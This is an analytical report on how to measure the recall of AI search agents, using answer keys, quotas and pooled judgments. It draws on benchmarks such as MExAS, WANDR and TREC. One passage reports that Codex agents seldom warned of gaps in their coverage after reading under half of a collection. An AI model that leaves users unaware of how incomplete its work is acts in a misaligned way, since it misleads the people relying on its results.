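The best models have matched a person working alone, even though they read only the excerpts that the search engine returned. OpenRouter did not let them open full pages, and it expects agents that can do so to score higher. The comparison with people is rough because it compares results on 100 questions with results on 20. By the Wilson formula, 21 correct answers out of 100 are consistent with a true rate of 14% to 30%, and 4 out of 20 with a rate of 8% to 42%.

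The four models have nearly the same scores on whole tables, although their scores on cells differ by up to 16 points. A table fails if a single cell is wrong, so the result depends heavily on the table's size. An agent that got each cell right 999 times in 1,000, with independent errors, would complete the 2,665-cell Taylor Swift table about 7% of the time and the Fresno table 97% of the time. The share of whole tables is a poor measure of how much an agent misses. A customer who wants to know how many companies are absent from a list needs recall on the members of the set, which an F1 score on cells doesn't measure.

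### Document collections with labels

An evaluator can also start from fully labeled collections. *MExAS* did this in November 2026 with ten collections, the smallest of which had 4,676 documents. The answer list for "find every clinical statement that contains a medical error" is the set of documents with that label. Zhang and colleagues kept correct documents scarce, between 3.7% and 8.4% of each collection, and ran each agent 100 times, once on each of ten random halves of each collection.

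Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average F1, at 64.4%. Its precision of 61% was slightly below the two Codex agents' 65%, but its higher recall more than made up for the difference.

To test whether the agents had trouble judging documents or finding them, Zhang and colleagues also gave each agent just 100 documents per task, half of them correct. Every agent then scored an F1 of 93% or 94%. Part of the 30-point difference arises because a collection with 95% wrong documents offers far more chances for false positives. But false positives lower precision and don't explain why the Codex agents missed a third of the correct documents.

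What the agents read explains their results. On the largest collection, the Codex agent whose recall was below 18% looked at 295 of the 290,956 pairs, wrote rules for spotting contradictions (negations, clashing numbers, clashing dates), and ran them over the whole collection, refining them several times. By the end, the model had still not read 98.9% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 split the same collection into 179 chunks and had a smaller model read each one, which raised recall to 80%. The smaller model marked 5,161 pairs "uncertain". Claude Opus 5.5 looked at 30 of these and put all 5,161 on its list. Its precision was 55%.

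Even after reading less than half of a collection, the Codex agents seldom warned of gaps, and only the known total reveals them.

Zhang and colleagues took their labels from older datasets, and they acknowledge that some are wrong and that some correct documents lack a label. They argue that this should not change the ranking of agents by precision, since all the agents are scored against the same labels. That follows only if the missing labels affect every agent equally. An agent that is unusually good at finding correct documents the original annotators overlooked will lose more precision than the others.

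Some labels also depend on information outside the collection. In the programming task, agents had to find submissions that a contest judge had rejected. In one run the collection had 305 of these, and 221 passed every sample test the agent could see, failing only on the judge's hidden tests. The agent missed 197 of the 221. An expert could still have found the bugs by reading the code, so the answer key isn't unfair. But the low recall in that task reflects the difficulty of judging programs more than the difficulty of searching.

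### A quota in place of a key

*WANDR*, which Perplexity released in July 2026, has no key at all. Each task asks for a stated number of records, and the stated number takes the place of the unknown total:

quota recall = correct records returned / records the task asks for

In WANDR, a record counts only if the page cited for it supports it, and a missing record earns nothing. MarkTechPost's *Perplexity AI Releases WANDR* reports 500 tasks, and the description of Video Highlight's *The Most Brutal AI Benchmark Ever Made* reports 170,495 records in total, or about 341 per task. At five minutes per record, a person would need about 14,000 hours to check one agent's full set.

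Suppose the semiconductor request had asked for a fixed number of companies, and that companies beyond that number earn nothing. The scores of agents A, B and C would then depend on the number chosen:

| Companies requested | A (80 correct) | B (50 correct) | C (32 correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 100 | 80% | 50% | 32% |
| 400 | 20% | 13% | 8% |

If 160 correct companies exist, A's true recall is 50% in every row. With a quota of 50, A and B would both score 100%, although A found 30 more companies. With a quota of 400, even an agent that found all 160 would score only 40%. As long as no agent reaches the quota, ranking agents on a single question by quota score gives the same order as ranking them by true recall, because both scores divide the same counts by a constant. But the percentage measures only the share of the quota filled, so it doesn't show how many correct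 companies the agent missed.

Measuring against a fixed quota works well for someone who needs any 300 sales leads, but not for an investor looking for new drugs, who could receive the full number of records requested and still miss the most important candidate.

*WANDR*'s score also depends on both finding a record and supporting it with a citation. A correct record with a poor citation fails, as it would under any citation check, and according to Video Highlight up to 68% of the cited pages did not support the claim. An agent with a low score may have found many correct records but cited them badly.

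At launch, Perplexity's Search as Code came first. MarkTechPost reports that it had an F1 of 0.363 under "soft" scoring and 0.133 under "hard" scoring, which requires full credit for a record. Video Highlight reports that Anthropic's system scored about 0.25 and all the others under 0.13. It also describes the leader's hard score as full credit on one in seven of the required records. That is exact only if the agent returned as many records as the task requested. If it returned fewer, its precision was higher than its quota recall, and it earned full credit on fewer than one in seven of the requested records.

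The Decoder's *Perplexity's Search as Code lets AI models write their own search pipelines* notes that the product led on four of the five benchmarks Perplexity chose, with its widest margin on *WANDR*, and advises caution about self-reported results. The design of *WANDR* could favour Perplexity, which made it. According to Perplexity's setup instructions, the grading software fetches cited pages through Perplexity's own service and uses OpenAI's models to judge them. If that service can't open a page, the agent that cited it may lose credit, and Perplexity's agent is presumably less likely to cite such pages. NewsCatcher had the same problem when it had to fetch its competitors' pages, and it gave them the benefit of the doubt. The code is public, so anyone can rerun *WANDR* with a different fetching service, though the instructions warn that a full run can be very expensive.

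### Whether a known answer makes the question easier

There are good reasons to expect agents to do worse on the semiconductor request than on questions with a key.

Many questions with an answer key also have a known list of candidates. In the sample prompts that Gupta and colleagues print, the agent chooses among US states, Canadian provinces, the 65 cities in a house-price index, or the countries in the World Bank's data. It can list all the candidates at the start and look each one up, so it may get a figure wrong but is unlikely to miss a candidate. In Chang and Zhang's notation, the share of the collection that the agent has considered is 1 from the outset, which removes the problem of unseen correct items that arises on the open web.

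Official sets have a similar advantage. *Ko-WideSearch* ties each table to one main page that lists the members, so an agent that finds this page has the whole set. The results fit this. GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 92.8% on membership, against 53.7% on rows with every cell right. In a separate run on a subset of the tables, its precision on membership was 85% and its recall 86%, so it missed members no more often than it included wrong ones. In *WideSearch*, by contrast, recall was well below precision in every group of questions. Larger sets in *Ko-WideSearch* were no harder either. The average F1 on complete rows was 35% both for tables of 8 to 15 rows and for tables of more than 30, because the largest sets were often sports seasons, which are easy to list systematically. In *MExAS*, where no page lists the answers, the Codex agents' recall dropped steeply as the collections grew.

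These benchmarks use different models, languages and tasks, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Their results agree in direction, though, and recall measured against official lists will probably overestimate recall on open-ended questions.

A closed version of the semiconductor request might be "List every exhibitor at this year's regional chip-equipment fair." This question has an exact total, and the fair's website probably lists every exhibitor, so an agent could score 100% by finding one page. The original request also covers a firm that skips trade fairs and has a single web page in Vietnamese, and finding that firm takes a different kind of search.

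The evaluator can reduce the difference by blocking the official page, and any copies of it, during the test. The agent then has to find the exhibitors through company announcements, local news and other scattered sources, while the evaluator keeps the complete list for scoring. Even so, the list includes only companies organised enough to book a stand. An evaluator who uses closed questions should at least choose sets whose members vary as much in size, language and publicity as the items the customer wants.

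### What an incomplete key does to the scores

An answer key that lacks some correct items distorts both precision and recall. Measured precision falls when an agent returns one of the missing items, because the item is counted as an error. Measured recall can rise or fall, depending on which items are missing.

If the key is a random selection of the correct items, recall comes out about right. Suppose 160 correct companies exist and the key has 50 of them, drawn at random. Agent A found half of the 160 and will, on average, have found half of the 50. Real keys are rarely random, because the people who compile them find the easy items first. Suppose the 50 companies on the key came mainly from an English-language trade directory that agent B also relies on. The key might then be made up as follows:

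| Found by | On the key |
|---|---|
| All three agents | 10 |
| A and B only | 20 |
| B and C only | 2 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 10 |
| None of them | 5 |

Against this key, A's recall is 33/50, or 66%, and B's is 42/50, or 84%. B appears more thorough, although it found 50 correct companies and A found 80. The evaluator would not notice the error from the scores, because the key's length and both results look plausible.

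This has happened in experiments. Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*, built a test from Wikipedia in which each query describes a group, such as journals about linguistics, and a passage is correct if it shows that something belongs to the group. They tried to label every correct passage, then scored search systems using only some of the labels. The partial labels could rank the systems misleadingly, but the ranking converged on the one from the full set as the researchers added labels.

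*Grading the Unannotated* (2026) reports on a contest to extract skills from text, whose original labels were yes or no. The organisers added fuller, graded judgments and compared the two rankings of the 154 submissions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the best submission from each of the 39 teams, it was 0.80. The original labels would have roughly separated strong teams from weak ones, but they would not have settled the order of teams with close scores. Many scores were close, and the teams in places 6 to 11 finished within 0.003 of each other. Some of the disagreement is unrelated to completeness, because the two rankings also used different scoring formulas, and the fuller judgments gave partial credit to skills that the original labels had counted as wrong.

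A published review's reference list is a flawed answer key for testing literature search agents. Authors choose references to support their text, so they cite one paper where five would do and include papers on methods or background that have little to do with the topic. They also leave out papers they don't know about and can't cite anything published after they finished. As a result, an agent loses precision when it finds relevant papers that the review left out, and loses recall when it correctly ignores an irrelevant reference such as a statistics textbook.

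*MExAS* makes a related choice in one of its legal collections, but states it openly. Agents look for passages whose hidden citation refers to one of four court cases. The answer key is exact because it records what each judge cited. It would be less reliable for identifying which passages a lawyer researching those cases should read, since a judge could have made the same point by citing another case.

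### How keys age

An answer key that is complete when published gets worse over time. Adding a date to the question keeps the right answer fixed, as when *Ko-WideSearch* asks for the size of an airline's fleet as of June 2026. The evidence for that answer can still change, and Gupta and colleagues warn that a key can become outdated when a source website disappears or changes substantially. They consider regular manual reviews unavoidable.

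The Fresno question is an example. It asks about clinics in 2024, when only one of the six on the key opened on Saturdays. The agent gave Saturday hours for a second clinic and was marked wrong on that cell. If that clinic has since extended its hours, the agent may have read its current website accurately and still be wrong about 2024. Scoring against the key can't distinguish this from a careless mistake. The effect grows each year and penalises agents that rely on up-to-date pages.

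Publishing a benchmark's questions and answers can also make its scores less reliable, because new models may learn the answers in training and agents may find them while searching. Either would raise measured recall even if the agent had not become better at searching. OpenRouter warns that memorisation can raise scores on the public *WideSearch* questions over time. To limit such leaks, *Ko-WideSearch* releases its data only on request, and its author has published the software that builds the tables so that others can make new ones.

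A quota avoids part of this, because there is no list to leak or correct, and the grader reads the current version of the cited pages. But a quota can also become outdated. If a task asks for 300 companies of a certain kind and mergers leave only 250, no agent can score above 83%, and a model released after the mergers will look worse than its predecessor.

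## Pooling correct items across systems

When no official list covers a request, the evaluator can use pooling, which combines the correct items found by several systems into one answer key. Information retrieval researchers have tested when pooling works for much of its 50-year history, and their results help in interpreting the recall figures that AI companies now publish.

### Where the method comes from

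In early tests of search systems, people judged every document for every question, which limited the collections to a few thousand documents. To allow larger collections, Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975 that people judge only the documents found for each question by several independent searches, made by any means available.

Pooling became standard through TREC, which began in 1992. Its organisers gave research groups documents and questions for little or no money, and each group ran its own system and sent back the results. TREC therefore got independent searches without paying for them.

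*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes how pooling worked at TREC-8 in 1999. The collection had about 525,000 documents and 50 questions, and 41 groups submitted 129 sets of ranked results. For each question, the organisers merged the top 100 documents from 71 of these sets. Removing duplicates reduced the 7,100 results to an average of 1,737 documents per question. Assessors judged all 86,830 pooled documents and found 4,728 relevant ones. Unjudged documents, which made up 99.7% of the collection for a typical question, counted as irrelevant.

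Test builders still save work this way. *QO-Bench* (2026) tests systems on finding events in 22,984 articles. Checking every article for eight types of event was infeasible, so 1,376 of 16,414 candidates were judged and 614 were accepted.

A TREC system ranked its documents, so its top 100 included many that it placed low, and about 95% of the judged documents were irrelevant. But a search agent usually returns only the items it has accepted, with no lower ranks to examine. If all three agents looked at a correct company and wrongly discarded it, the company never reaches the grader. NewsCatcher reduced this problem a little by setting each product to return as many results as possible.

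Using the pool as an answer key depends on two assumptions. The pool has to contain nearly all the correct items, or recall will come out too high. The missing items also have to be equally hard for every system to find, or the key will be unfair to a system that finds them.

### Tests of the two assumptions

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined both assumptions using TREC's early pools. The pools were incomplete and had probably missed many relevant documents, so measured recall was too high. But the comparison between systems looked reliable. According to a summary published by TREC, both could be true because the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems, although very unevenly across questions.

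Zobel tested whether pooling is fair to new systems by treating each set of results in the pool as if it came from one. The test removed from the key any relevant documents that only this set had contributed, then scored the set again. A large drop would mean that a system outside the pool could be scored unfairly. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports average changes of 0.5% for TREC-5 and 2.2% for TREC-3. The scores were forms of average precision, which rewards a system for ranking relevant documents near the top.

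Results from the same research group often overlap heavily, so a later version of the test removes every item that only one group found. For TREC-8, this still changed scores by only 0.8% on average. Replacing the assessors can change scores by as much, so researchers treated differences of this size as noise. Scores changed more, by 6.3% and 8.0%, for two multilingual collections, where few groups had taken part in some of the languages.

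Voorhees and colleagues later tested the TREC-8 pool on results that had not contributed to it. They used five new sets of results, three of them from neural search models, and 52 old sets. TREC assessors judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found 158 relevant, which increased the number of known relevant documents by about 3%. The ranking of systems hardly changed.

The evidence is less reassuring for larger collections. In 2005, TREC pooled the top 55 documents per question from each of 50 sets of results, drawn from about a million news articles. One set came from Buckley's company, Sabir Research. TREC had used the same questions in earlier rounds with a different collection, so Sabir's system took the documents known to be relevant there and searched for the 250 words that occurred most often in them. Its score was only slightly above the median, but about 405 of the 2,750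 documents it contributed were relevant ones that no other set contributed. Without those documents in the answer key, its score would have been 23% lower.

Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the words in the questions' titles. Most systems rank documents containing these words first, and a bigger collection has more such documents, so they can fill the pool before other kinds of relevant document get in. On average, a title word appeared in 72% of the relevant documents in the new collection, compared with 59% for the same questions in the older, smaller one. The two collections also differed in other ways, but Buckley and colleagues found these unlikely to explain a difference that appeared in 48 of the 50 questions.

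| Collection | Documents | Judged per question | Share of judged documents relevant | Average change when one group's unique finds leave the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 news and government documents | 528,155 | 1,737 | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| 2005 news articles | 1,033,461 | 756 | 17.4% | 3.2% |
| 2004 web pages | 25,000,000 | 1,189 | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| 2005 web pages | 25,000,000 | 906 | 23.0% | 3.9% |

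Buckley and colleagues think the 3.9% for the 2005 web pages makes the answer key look better than it is. The assessors judged only about 0.004% of the collection for each question. Nearly every group had searched with the title words, so removing one group's unique finds left a key that still favored pages containing those words. Buckley and colleagues found the same bias in the news collection only because one group had searched differently.

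The same could happen with agents A, B and C. If all three start by searching in English for "semiconductor equipment manufacturer Malaysia", they may all miss a firm that describes itself as a precision engineering company, and comparing their lists would not reveal the missing firm.

### Pooled recall and leave-one-out recall

An evaluator can calculate two kinds of recall from a pool:

pooled recall = correct items this system returned / correct items in the pool

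leave-one-out recall = correct items found by both this system and at least one other / correct items found by the other systems

NewsCatcher calls pooled recall "observable recall". Agent A found 80 of the 104 correct companies in the pool, so its pooled recall is 77%. Its leave-one-out recall is the share of the correct companies found by B or C that A also found, which is 44 of 68, or 65%. This amounts to Zobel's test applied to recall, because it removes A's 36 unique finds from both A's list and the pool.

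| Agent | Correct companies | Pooled recall | Found by the other two | Of those, also found by this agent | Leave-one-out recall | True recall if 160 exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 77% | 68 | 44 | 65% | 50% |
| B | 50 | 48% | 92 | 38 | 41% | 31% |
| C | 32 | 31% | 96 | 24 | 25% | 20% |

Pooled recall can't be lower than true recall if the verdicts and the merging are right. Leave-one-out recall is often too high, because well-known companies are easy for every agent to find, but it can be too low if the other agents search places that the agent being measured never visits.

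A system's pooled recall also depends on which other systems are tested. If the evaluator had tested only B and C, the pool would hold 68 correct companies, and pooled recall would be 74% for B and 47% for C. Adding A lowers these figures to 48% and 31%, although neither system's results change.

The ratio between B and C stays the same because both divide by the same pool. On a single question, the ratio of two systems' pooled recalls equals the ratio of their true recalls, however incomplete the pool is, provided that the grader judged everything both systems returned. NewsCatcher correctly makes a similar argument to defend its relative comparisons, but the argument doesn't apply to the percentages themselves. NewsCatcher wrote that the 86.8% in its first benchmark meant "we find 5 out of 6 relevant events", which would be true only if the four products together had found every relevant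 event.

Adding a system to the pool can't change how the existing systems rank by pooled recall on a single question, but it can change how they rank when recall is averaged over several questions. Each correct item counts for more on a question with a small pool, and the new system may enlarge some pools more than others.

### Why the biggest contributor scores high

Let s be the number of correct items that a system shares with at least one other, u the number that it alone found, and o the number that the others found. Then

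pooled recall = (s + u) / (o + u)

leave-one-out recall = s / o

The system's unique finds count in both the numerator and denominator of the first fraction, so pooled recall approaches 100% as u grows, no matter how many of the others' finds the system missed. If A had found 200 more correct companies that B and C missed, its pooled recall would rise from 77% to 280/304, or 92%, while its leave-one-out recall would stay at 65%.

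Finding those extra companies would be a real achievement, and leave-one-out recall gives A no credit for it. Pooled recall does, but it is calculated as if A missed only the 24 companies it is known to have missed. Reporting both figures shows how much of the score depends on A's own contribution to the key.

The pool can't contain more than 162 items, the sum of the lists' correct-item counts, so A's pooled recall could not have been below 49%.

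### Pools in published tests of search agents

Parallel's 61% comes from its November 2025 test of 40 requests. One request was for wedding venues in Florida that met conditions on capacity, catering, space and availability. The answer key consisted of every correct match found by at least one of the systems tested.

| System | Pooled recall |
|---|---|
| Parallel FindAll Pro | 61.3% |
| Parallel FindAll Core | 52.5% |
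| Parallel FindAll Base | 30.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 21% |
| Exa | 19.2% |
| Anthropic Deep Research | 15.3% |

Parallel's chart gives OpenAI 19.5% instead of 21%, which makes little difference. Three of the six systems are Parallel's own. The recalls of the other three sum to 55.5%, so they found at most that share of the pool, and at least 44% of it consists of items that only Parallel's products found. FindAll Pro is probably more thorough than its rivals on such requests, but its 61% recall is measured against a pool that came largely from its own product family. Calculating leave-one-out recall would require the overlaps between systems, and Parallel gives only percentages.

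*Table-as-Search* (Lan, Henry and colleagues, 2026) follows Parallel's approach but also uses human experts. The team, at Alibaba, wrote 20 requests based on e-commerce work, such as finding 30 merchants that sell Adidas sneakers in Spain and meet conditions on price and experience. The answer key combines verified matches from commercial systems, the team's own agents and the experts, and it grows as the team tests more systems. The team also keeps a list of known wrong answers so the experts don't have to reject the same merchant twice. On this test, the team's system had an F1 of 55.9% for finding merchants, compared with 51.2% for Google's Gemini Deep Research.

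Old scores go out of date as the key grows. If the evaluator scored agent A when only A and B had contributed, A's pooled recall would be 80/96, or 83%. After C's results are added, the same list scores 77%. The evaluator should therefore store every system's list and rescore all of them whenever the key grows. The fixed request for 30 merchants also limits recall. Once the key for a request has 50 merchants, an agent that returns the 30 it was asked for can't exceed 60% recall, unless the scoring divides by 30 instead of 50.

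NewsCatcher's March 2026 test covered five products and 32 queries, such as all airport accidents in the first week of March. Together, the products found 6,025 different correct events, which make up the pool. NewsCatcher's own product found 4,807 of them (79.8%) and Exa's found 1,179 (19.6%). Manus found 5.7%, Parallel's FindAll Core 5.5% and OpenAI's Deep Research 0.9%.

FindAll Core's recall was 52.5% in Parallel's test and 5.5% in NewsCatcher's. Parallel mostly asked for companies and people, while NewsCatcher asked for events. The pools also differed, and in each test the company that ran it supplied much of the pool. NewsCatcher's test of cheaper products, run on the same number of queries, shows how much the pool can affect recall. Parallel's cheaper version found 263 correct events in that test and had a recall of 30.6%, because the pool held only 860. FindAll Core found 334 correct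 events, but its recall was only 5.5% because its pool was much larger.

The five products found 6,715 correct events in total, counting an event once for each product that found it. NewsCatcher's product found 4,807, so its recall against the pool would have been about 72% even if no two products had found the same event. Its reported 79.8% is not far above that minimum.

### What NewsCatcher's product missed among its rivals' finds

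NewsCatcher does not publish leave-one-out recall, but it does report how many of each rival's correct events its own product missed. Subtracting these from each rival's total gives the number that both found:

| Rival | Correct events found | Missed by NewsCatcher's product | Found by both | Share of rival's events that NewsCatcher's product found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 1,179 | 844 | 335 | 28% |
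| Manus | 342 | 206 | 136 | 40% |
| Parallel | 334 | 242 | 92 | 28% |
| OpenAI | 53 | 53 | 0 | 0% |

The leave-one-out recall of NewsCatcher's product against all four rivals combined must be between 22% and 32%. The rivals found 1,218 events that the product missed (6,025 − 4,807). The product shared 335 events with at least one rival if Exa also found every event that the product shared with Manus or Parallel, and 563 if no two rivals found the same shared event. Dividing by the total number of events the rivals found gives 335/1,553, or 22%, in the first case and 563/1,781, or 32%, in the second.

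The same calculation for NewsCatcher's first benchmark, where pooled recall was 86.8%, gives between 22% and 40%. By contrast, agent A's recall falls only from 77% to 65% when the items that no other system found are removed from the answer key.

NewsCatcher's product found 28% of Exa's events, and Exa found only 7% of NewsCatcher's, so these figures don't show that NewsCatcher's product is the less thorough one. The low overlap does suggest that many correct events lie outside the pool, since products that miss most of each other's events have probably all missed many others. The true recall of NewsCatcher's product might still be well above 28%, for at least three reasons.

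Some events that both products found may be counted as missed by NewsCatcher's product because the matching across products failed. If half of the 844 Exa events counted as missed were failed matches, NewsCatcher's product would have found 64% of Exa's events, and its pooled recall would rise to 86% because the pool would shrink. It is also suspicious that NewsCatcher's product is recorded as finding none of OpenAI's 53 events, since a product that found more than a quarter of the other rivals' events would almost never miss all 53 by chance. Either the matching broke down on OpenAI's results or the published figure is an error. A person could check for failed matches by taking 50 of the 844 events at random and looking for each one in NewsCatcher's list.

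Unchecked items that NewsCatcher counted as correct may also be responsible, but their effect is small. Exa had about 75 of them. If all 75 were wrong and NewsCatcher's product had missed every one, removing them would raise the 28% only to 30%. The effect could have been much larger in the first benchmark, which had far more unchecked events.

The products may also search different sources. NewsCatcher's product draws on the company's own index of two billion articles, so it could miss an accident reported only on a local authority's website. Its results on single queries in the first benchmark fit this explanation. On labour strikes, it missed only 3 of the 354 pooled events, so it must have found at least 7 of the 10 that Exa found. On data breaches, it found at least 10 of Exa's 16. However, on workplace accidents in Taiwan, Exa found 39 of 42 events and NewsCatcher's product found 9.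 Its recall may therefore be high for widely reported events and low for local ones. But poor matching of events reported in Chinese could produce the same pattern.

If the explanation is that the two products search different places, the 28% figure measures how well NewsCatcher's product covers the places Exa searches. This is useful to a customer who needs events from those places, but it does not estimate recall over all events.

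### How many systems, and which ones

A common way to decide when a pool is large enough is to add systems until the newest one contributes little. This can be misleading because each system's contribution depends on the order. Together, A, B and C find 104 correct companies. Added in the order A, B, C, they contribute 80, 16 and 8, so the pool appears nearly complete. Added in the order C, B, A, they contribute 32, 36 and 36, so the pool appears to be still growing steadily.

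Chang and Zhang give a rule that doesn't depend on the order. It divides the number of correct items that exactly one system found by the number of systems. If the systems are interchangeable, one more of the same kind will add no more than this on average. In the example, A alone found 36 companies, B alone 12 and C alone 8, so a fourth agent should add at most about 56/3, or 19, companies on average.

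Items that the fourth agent finds and the first three miss can't be more common than items that it finds and two given agents of those three miss, because the second condition is less demanding. If the agents are interchangeable, items of the second kind should be as common as items that a given one of the first three finds and the other two miss.

Agents A, B and C are not interchangeable, since A found more than twice as many companies as C. The limit also doesn't apply to a new kind of agent. A fourth agent that searched in Vietnamese and Thai could add far more than 19 companies, which is a good reason to include one. Systems that use different search engines, languages and sources add more to a pool than several systems that share an index. The evaluator could also adapt Sabir's method by giving an agent the 104 correct companies and asking it to search for others that describe themselves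 in similar words.

The rule suits repeated runs of one agent better, because those runs are interchangeable. If five runs produce 40 correct companies that appear in only one run each, a sixth run should add at most 8 new correct companies on average. Repeated runs are easy to arrange and can differ a lot. Lan and colleagues measured this with *WideSearch*, whose tables average 275 cells. Their multi-agent baseline filled 158 cells correctly in one run, and the best of four runs filled 199. Merging the four runs would give at least as many correct cells as the best one.

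Extra runs distort the comparison if only one agent gets them, because its runs then supply more of the pool. When calculating leave-one-out recall, the evaluator should treat all runs of one agent as a single contributor, as the stricter version of Zobel's test does with all runs from one research group. Parallel's three FindAll products should count as one contributor for the same reason.

Chang and Zhang also advise letting the agents search separately, judging everything that any of them returns, and recording which agents found each item. An agent that sees another's list before it searches will appear to confirm items it might never have found alone. Judging only the items that at least two agents return would take less work but produce a much worse key. In the example, only 48 of the 104 correct companies meet that condition, so the key would lose the other 56.

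When the pool is too large to judge in full, the grader can start with the most productive systems. In move-to-front pooling, the grader keeps reading one system's results while they are relevant and lowers that system's priority after an irrelevant one. Buckley and colleagues calculated that this method would have recovered 79% of the known relevant documents in their news collection with the same amount of judging as an ordinary pool 50 documents deep, and required judging only 48% of the irrelevant ones. The savings are smaller for agents, which return few wrong items. Only 38 of the 200 companies that A, B and C returned in total were wrong.

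### Adding human searchers

People have been the most valuable contributors to some pools. At TREC-8, 13 of the 129 sets of results involved human work, which ranged from small changes to the query to long sessions of searching and reading. Of the 4,728 relevant documents, 1,131 came only from these sets. To test whether newer software could have replaced the people, Voorhees and colleagues removed the 1,131 documents from the answer key and merged the rest with pools from the new neural systems and the unused old ones. The merged pool contained fewer than 100 of the 1,131.

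Removing the documents that only people had found left the ranking of systems almost the same, but it would have raised measured recall. An automatic system that found 1,800 relevant documents would have had a recall of 38% with the full key and 50% without those documents. Evaluators could therefore do without human searchers if they only want to know which of two agents is better, but they need them more if they want to know how much an agent misses.

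The organisers of NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC, ran manual searches themselves to improve their first pools. Today's agents search far better than the software of 1999, so adding human searchers may help less now. It will probably help most where people can use sources that the agents can't. For the semiconductor request, a searcher in Penang might know which local workshops supply the big factories, or could telephone an industrial park and ask for its tenant list.

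## Scoring items that nobody has judged

Suppose the evaluator tests a fourth agent, D, a month after the grader finished with A, B and C. D returns 80 distinct companies. The key of 104 correct companies contains 46 of them, and the grader rejected another 4 when an earlier agent returned them. Nobody has checked the other 30, so they are unjudged.

A, B and C all failed to return these 30 companies. Some probably don't qualify, and some may be the obscure manufacturers the customer hoped to find. A better agent may well return more of them than a worse one. *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* (Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues) calls pooled evaluation "inherently biased" against systems that did not contribute to the pool.

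### Four ways to score the new agent

The evaluator can count the 30 unjudged companies as wrong, drop them from D's list, judge them now, or report the range of scores from all 30 being wrong to all 30 being correct. Suppose a grader checks them and finds that 18 are correct.

| Treatment of the 30 companies | Precision | Recall against the key | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 46/80 = 58% | 46/104 = 44% | 50% |
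| Drop | 46/50 = 92% | 46/104 = 44% | 60% |
| Judge now | 64/80 = 80% | 64/122 = 52% | 63% |
| Report the range | 58% to 95% | 44% to 57% | 50% to 71% |

Counting unjudged items as wrong is the usual default in search research, according to *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015). This default makes agent D's precision a lower bound, because any of D's 30 unjudged items that proved correct would raise it. D's 44% recall is leave-one-out recall, since other agents supplied the whole answer key. Agent B's 48% is pooled recall, which includes 12 companies that only B found. A table with both recall figures would place D below B, although D found 64 correct companies and B found 50.

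As with companies whose pages nobody could open, dropping the 30 unjudged companies is safe only if they are correct as often as the rest of D's list, which is 92% of the time. That is unlikely, because another agent also returned every judged company on D's list, and companies that more than one agent returns are more likely to be correct. If no two of the first three agents returned the same wrong company, then all 48 companies that appeared on at least two of their lists were correct, compared with 56 of the 94 (60%) that appeared on only one. Dropping unjudged items also lets an agent pad its list without lowering its score, so D could add a thousand random firms and keep its 92%.

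Judging the 30 companies is the best choice for a list this short, since it takes about two and a half hours at five minutes each. It also adds correct answers to the key, which changes the other agents' recall.

When there are too many unjudged items to check, the range of possible scores can be reported instead. For precision, the width of the range is the unjudged share of the list, here 30/80, or 37.5 points. For recall, if x of the 30 are correct, the score is (46 + x) / (104 + x), which rises with x. This recall range reflects uncertainty about D's own list but not about correct companies that no agent returned, so D's true recall can fall below it. If 160 correct companies exist and D returned 64 of them, its true recall is 40%, which is below the range's minimum of 46/104, or 44%.

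An assumption about the unjudged items can narrow the range. In *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, Park works out how the uncertainty is distributed if every unjudged document has the same probability of being relevant. If each of D's 30 unjudged companies independently has a 60% chance of being correct, then about 95% of the time between 13 and 23 of them would be correct, and D's precision would be between 74% and 86%. The evaluator has to justify the 60%, though, and D may search very differently from A, B and C.

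The share of unjudged items should be reported next to every score. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of a TREC test on coronavirus papers, explains that comparisons are stable for most measures if both systems have a similar and preferably small number of unjudged documents. If the numbers are very different, researchers should require a larger difference in scores before they call one system better. That applies here, since A has no unjudged companies and D has 30.

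### Real events that counted as errors

In *QO-Bench*, unjudged items dominated one system's precision score. The system reads each news article once, stores the corporate events it finds in a database, and answers questions by querying the database. It stored 3,465 distinct events, about 5.6 times the 614 in the answer key, so most of them could not be confirmed from the key.

One question asked which firms had two kinds of event in 2013. The answer key listed two firms. The database system also returned Trimble, which announced and completed acquisitions that year, and the collection contained articles about those acquisitions. The scoring software counted Trimble as an error because it was not in the key.

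| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Empty lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the supporting articles | 52.2% | 78.3% | 66.5% | 17.1% |
| Event database | 37.9% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 11.8% |
| One search for passages | 25.2% | 45.2% | 38.6% | 32.7% |
| Several searches for passages | 23.9% | 42.1% | 41.3% | 48.8% |

The event database came second on recall and fourth on F1. *QO-Bench* attributes the drop to real events missing from the answer key and treats all the precision figures as lower bounds. The bound is valid, but it doesn't show how far above 28% the true precision lies. Trimble is one case of a real event missing from the key, but the database surely contains some extraction mistakes too. Someone could estimate the proportion of each by checking 100 randomly chosen extra events.

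Part of the fall also comes from how the scores are averaged. The precision and F1 columns average only the questions on which a system returned something, and the system that ran several searches returned nothing on nearly half of the questions. If each empty list counts as an F1 of zero, the average is about 28% for the event database, 26% for one search and 21% for several, which puts the database back in second place.

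The benchmark uses recall as its main score because unjudged items do not affect recall against a fixed key. To detect padded lists, the team also compared the length of each list with that of the key. On 42% of the questions, the event database returned more than twice as many items as the key contained. List length alone can't distinguish padding from real events that the key lacks.

All 1,376 candidates for this answer key came from a commercial database of corporate events. A candidate entered the key only if three language models agreed that a particular article supported it, so the 762 that failed may include real events with little news coverage.

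### Scores that search researchers built for missing judgments

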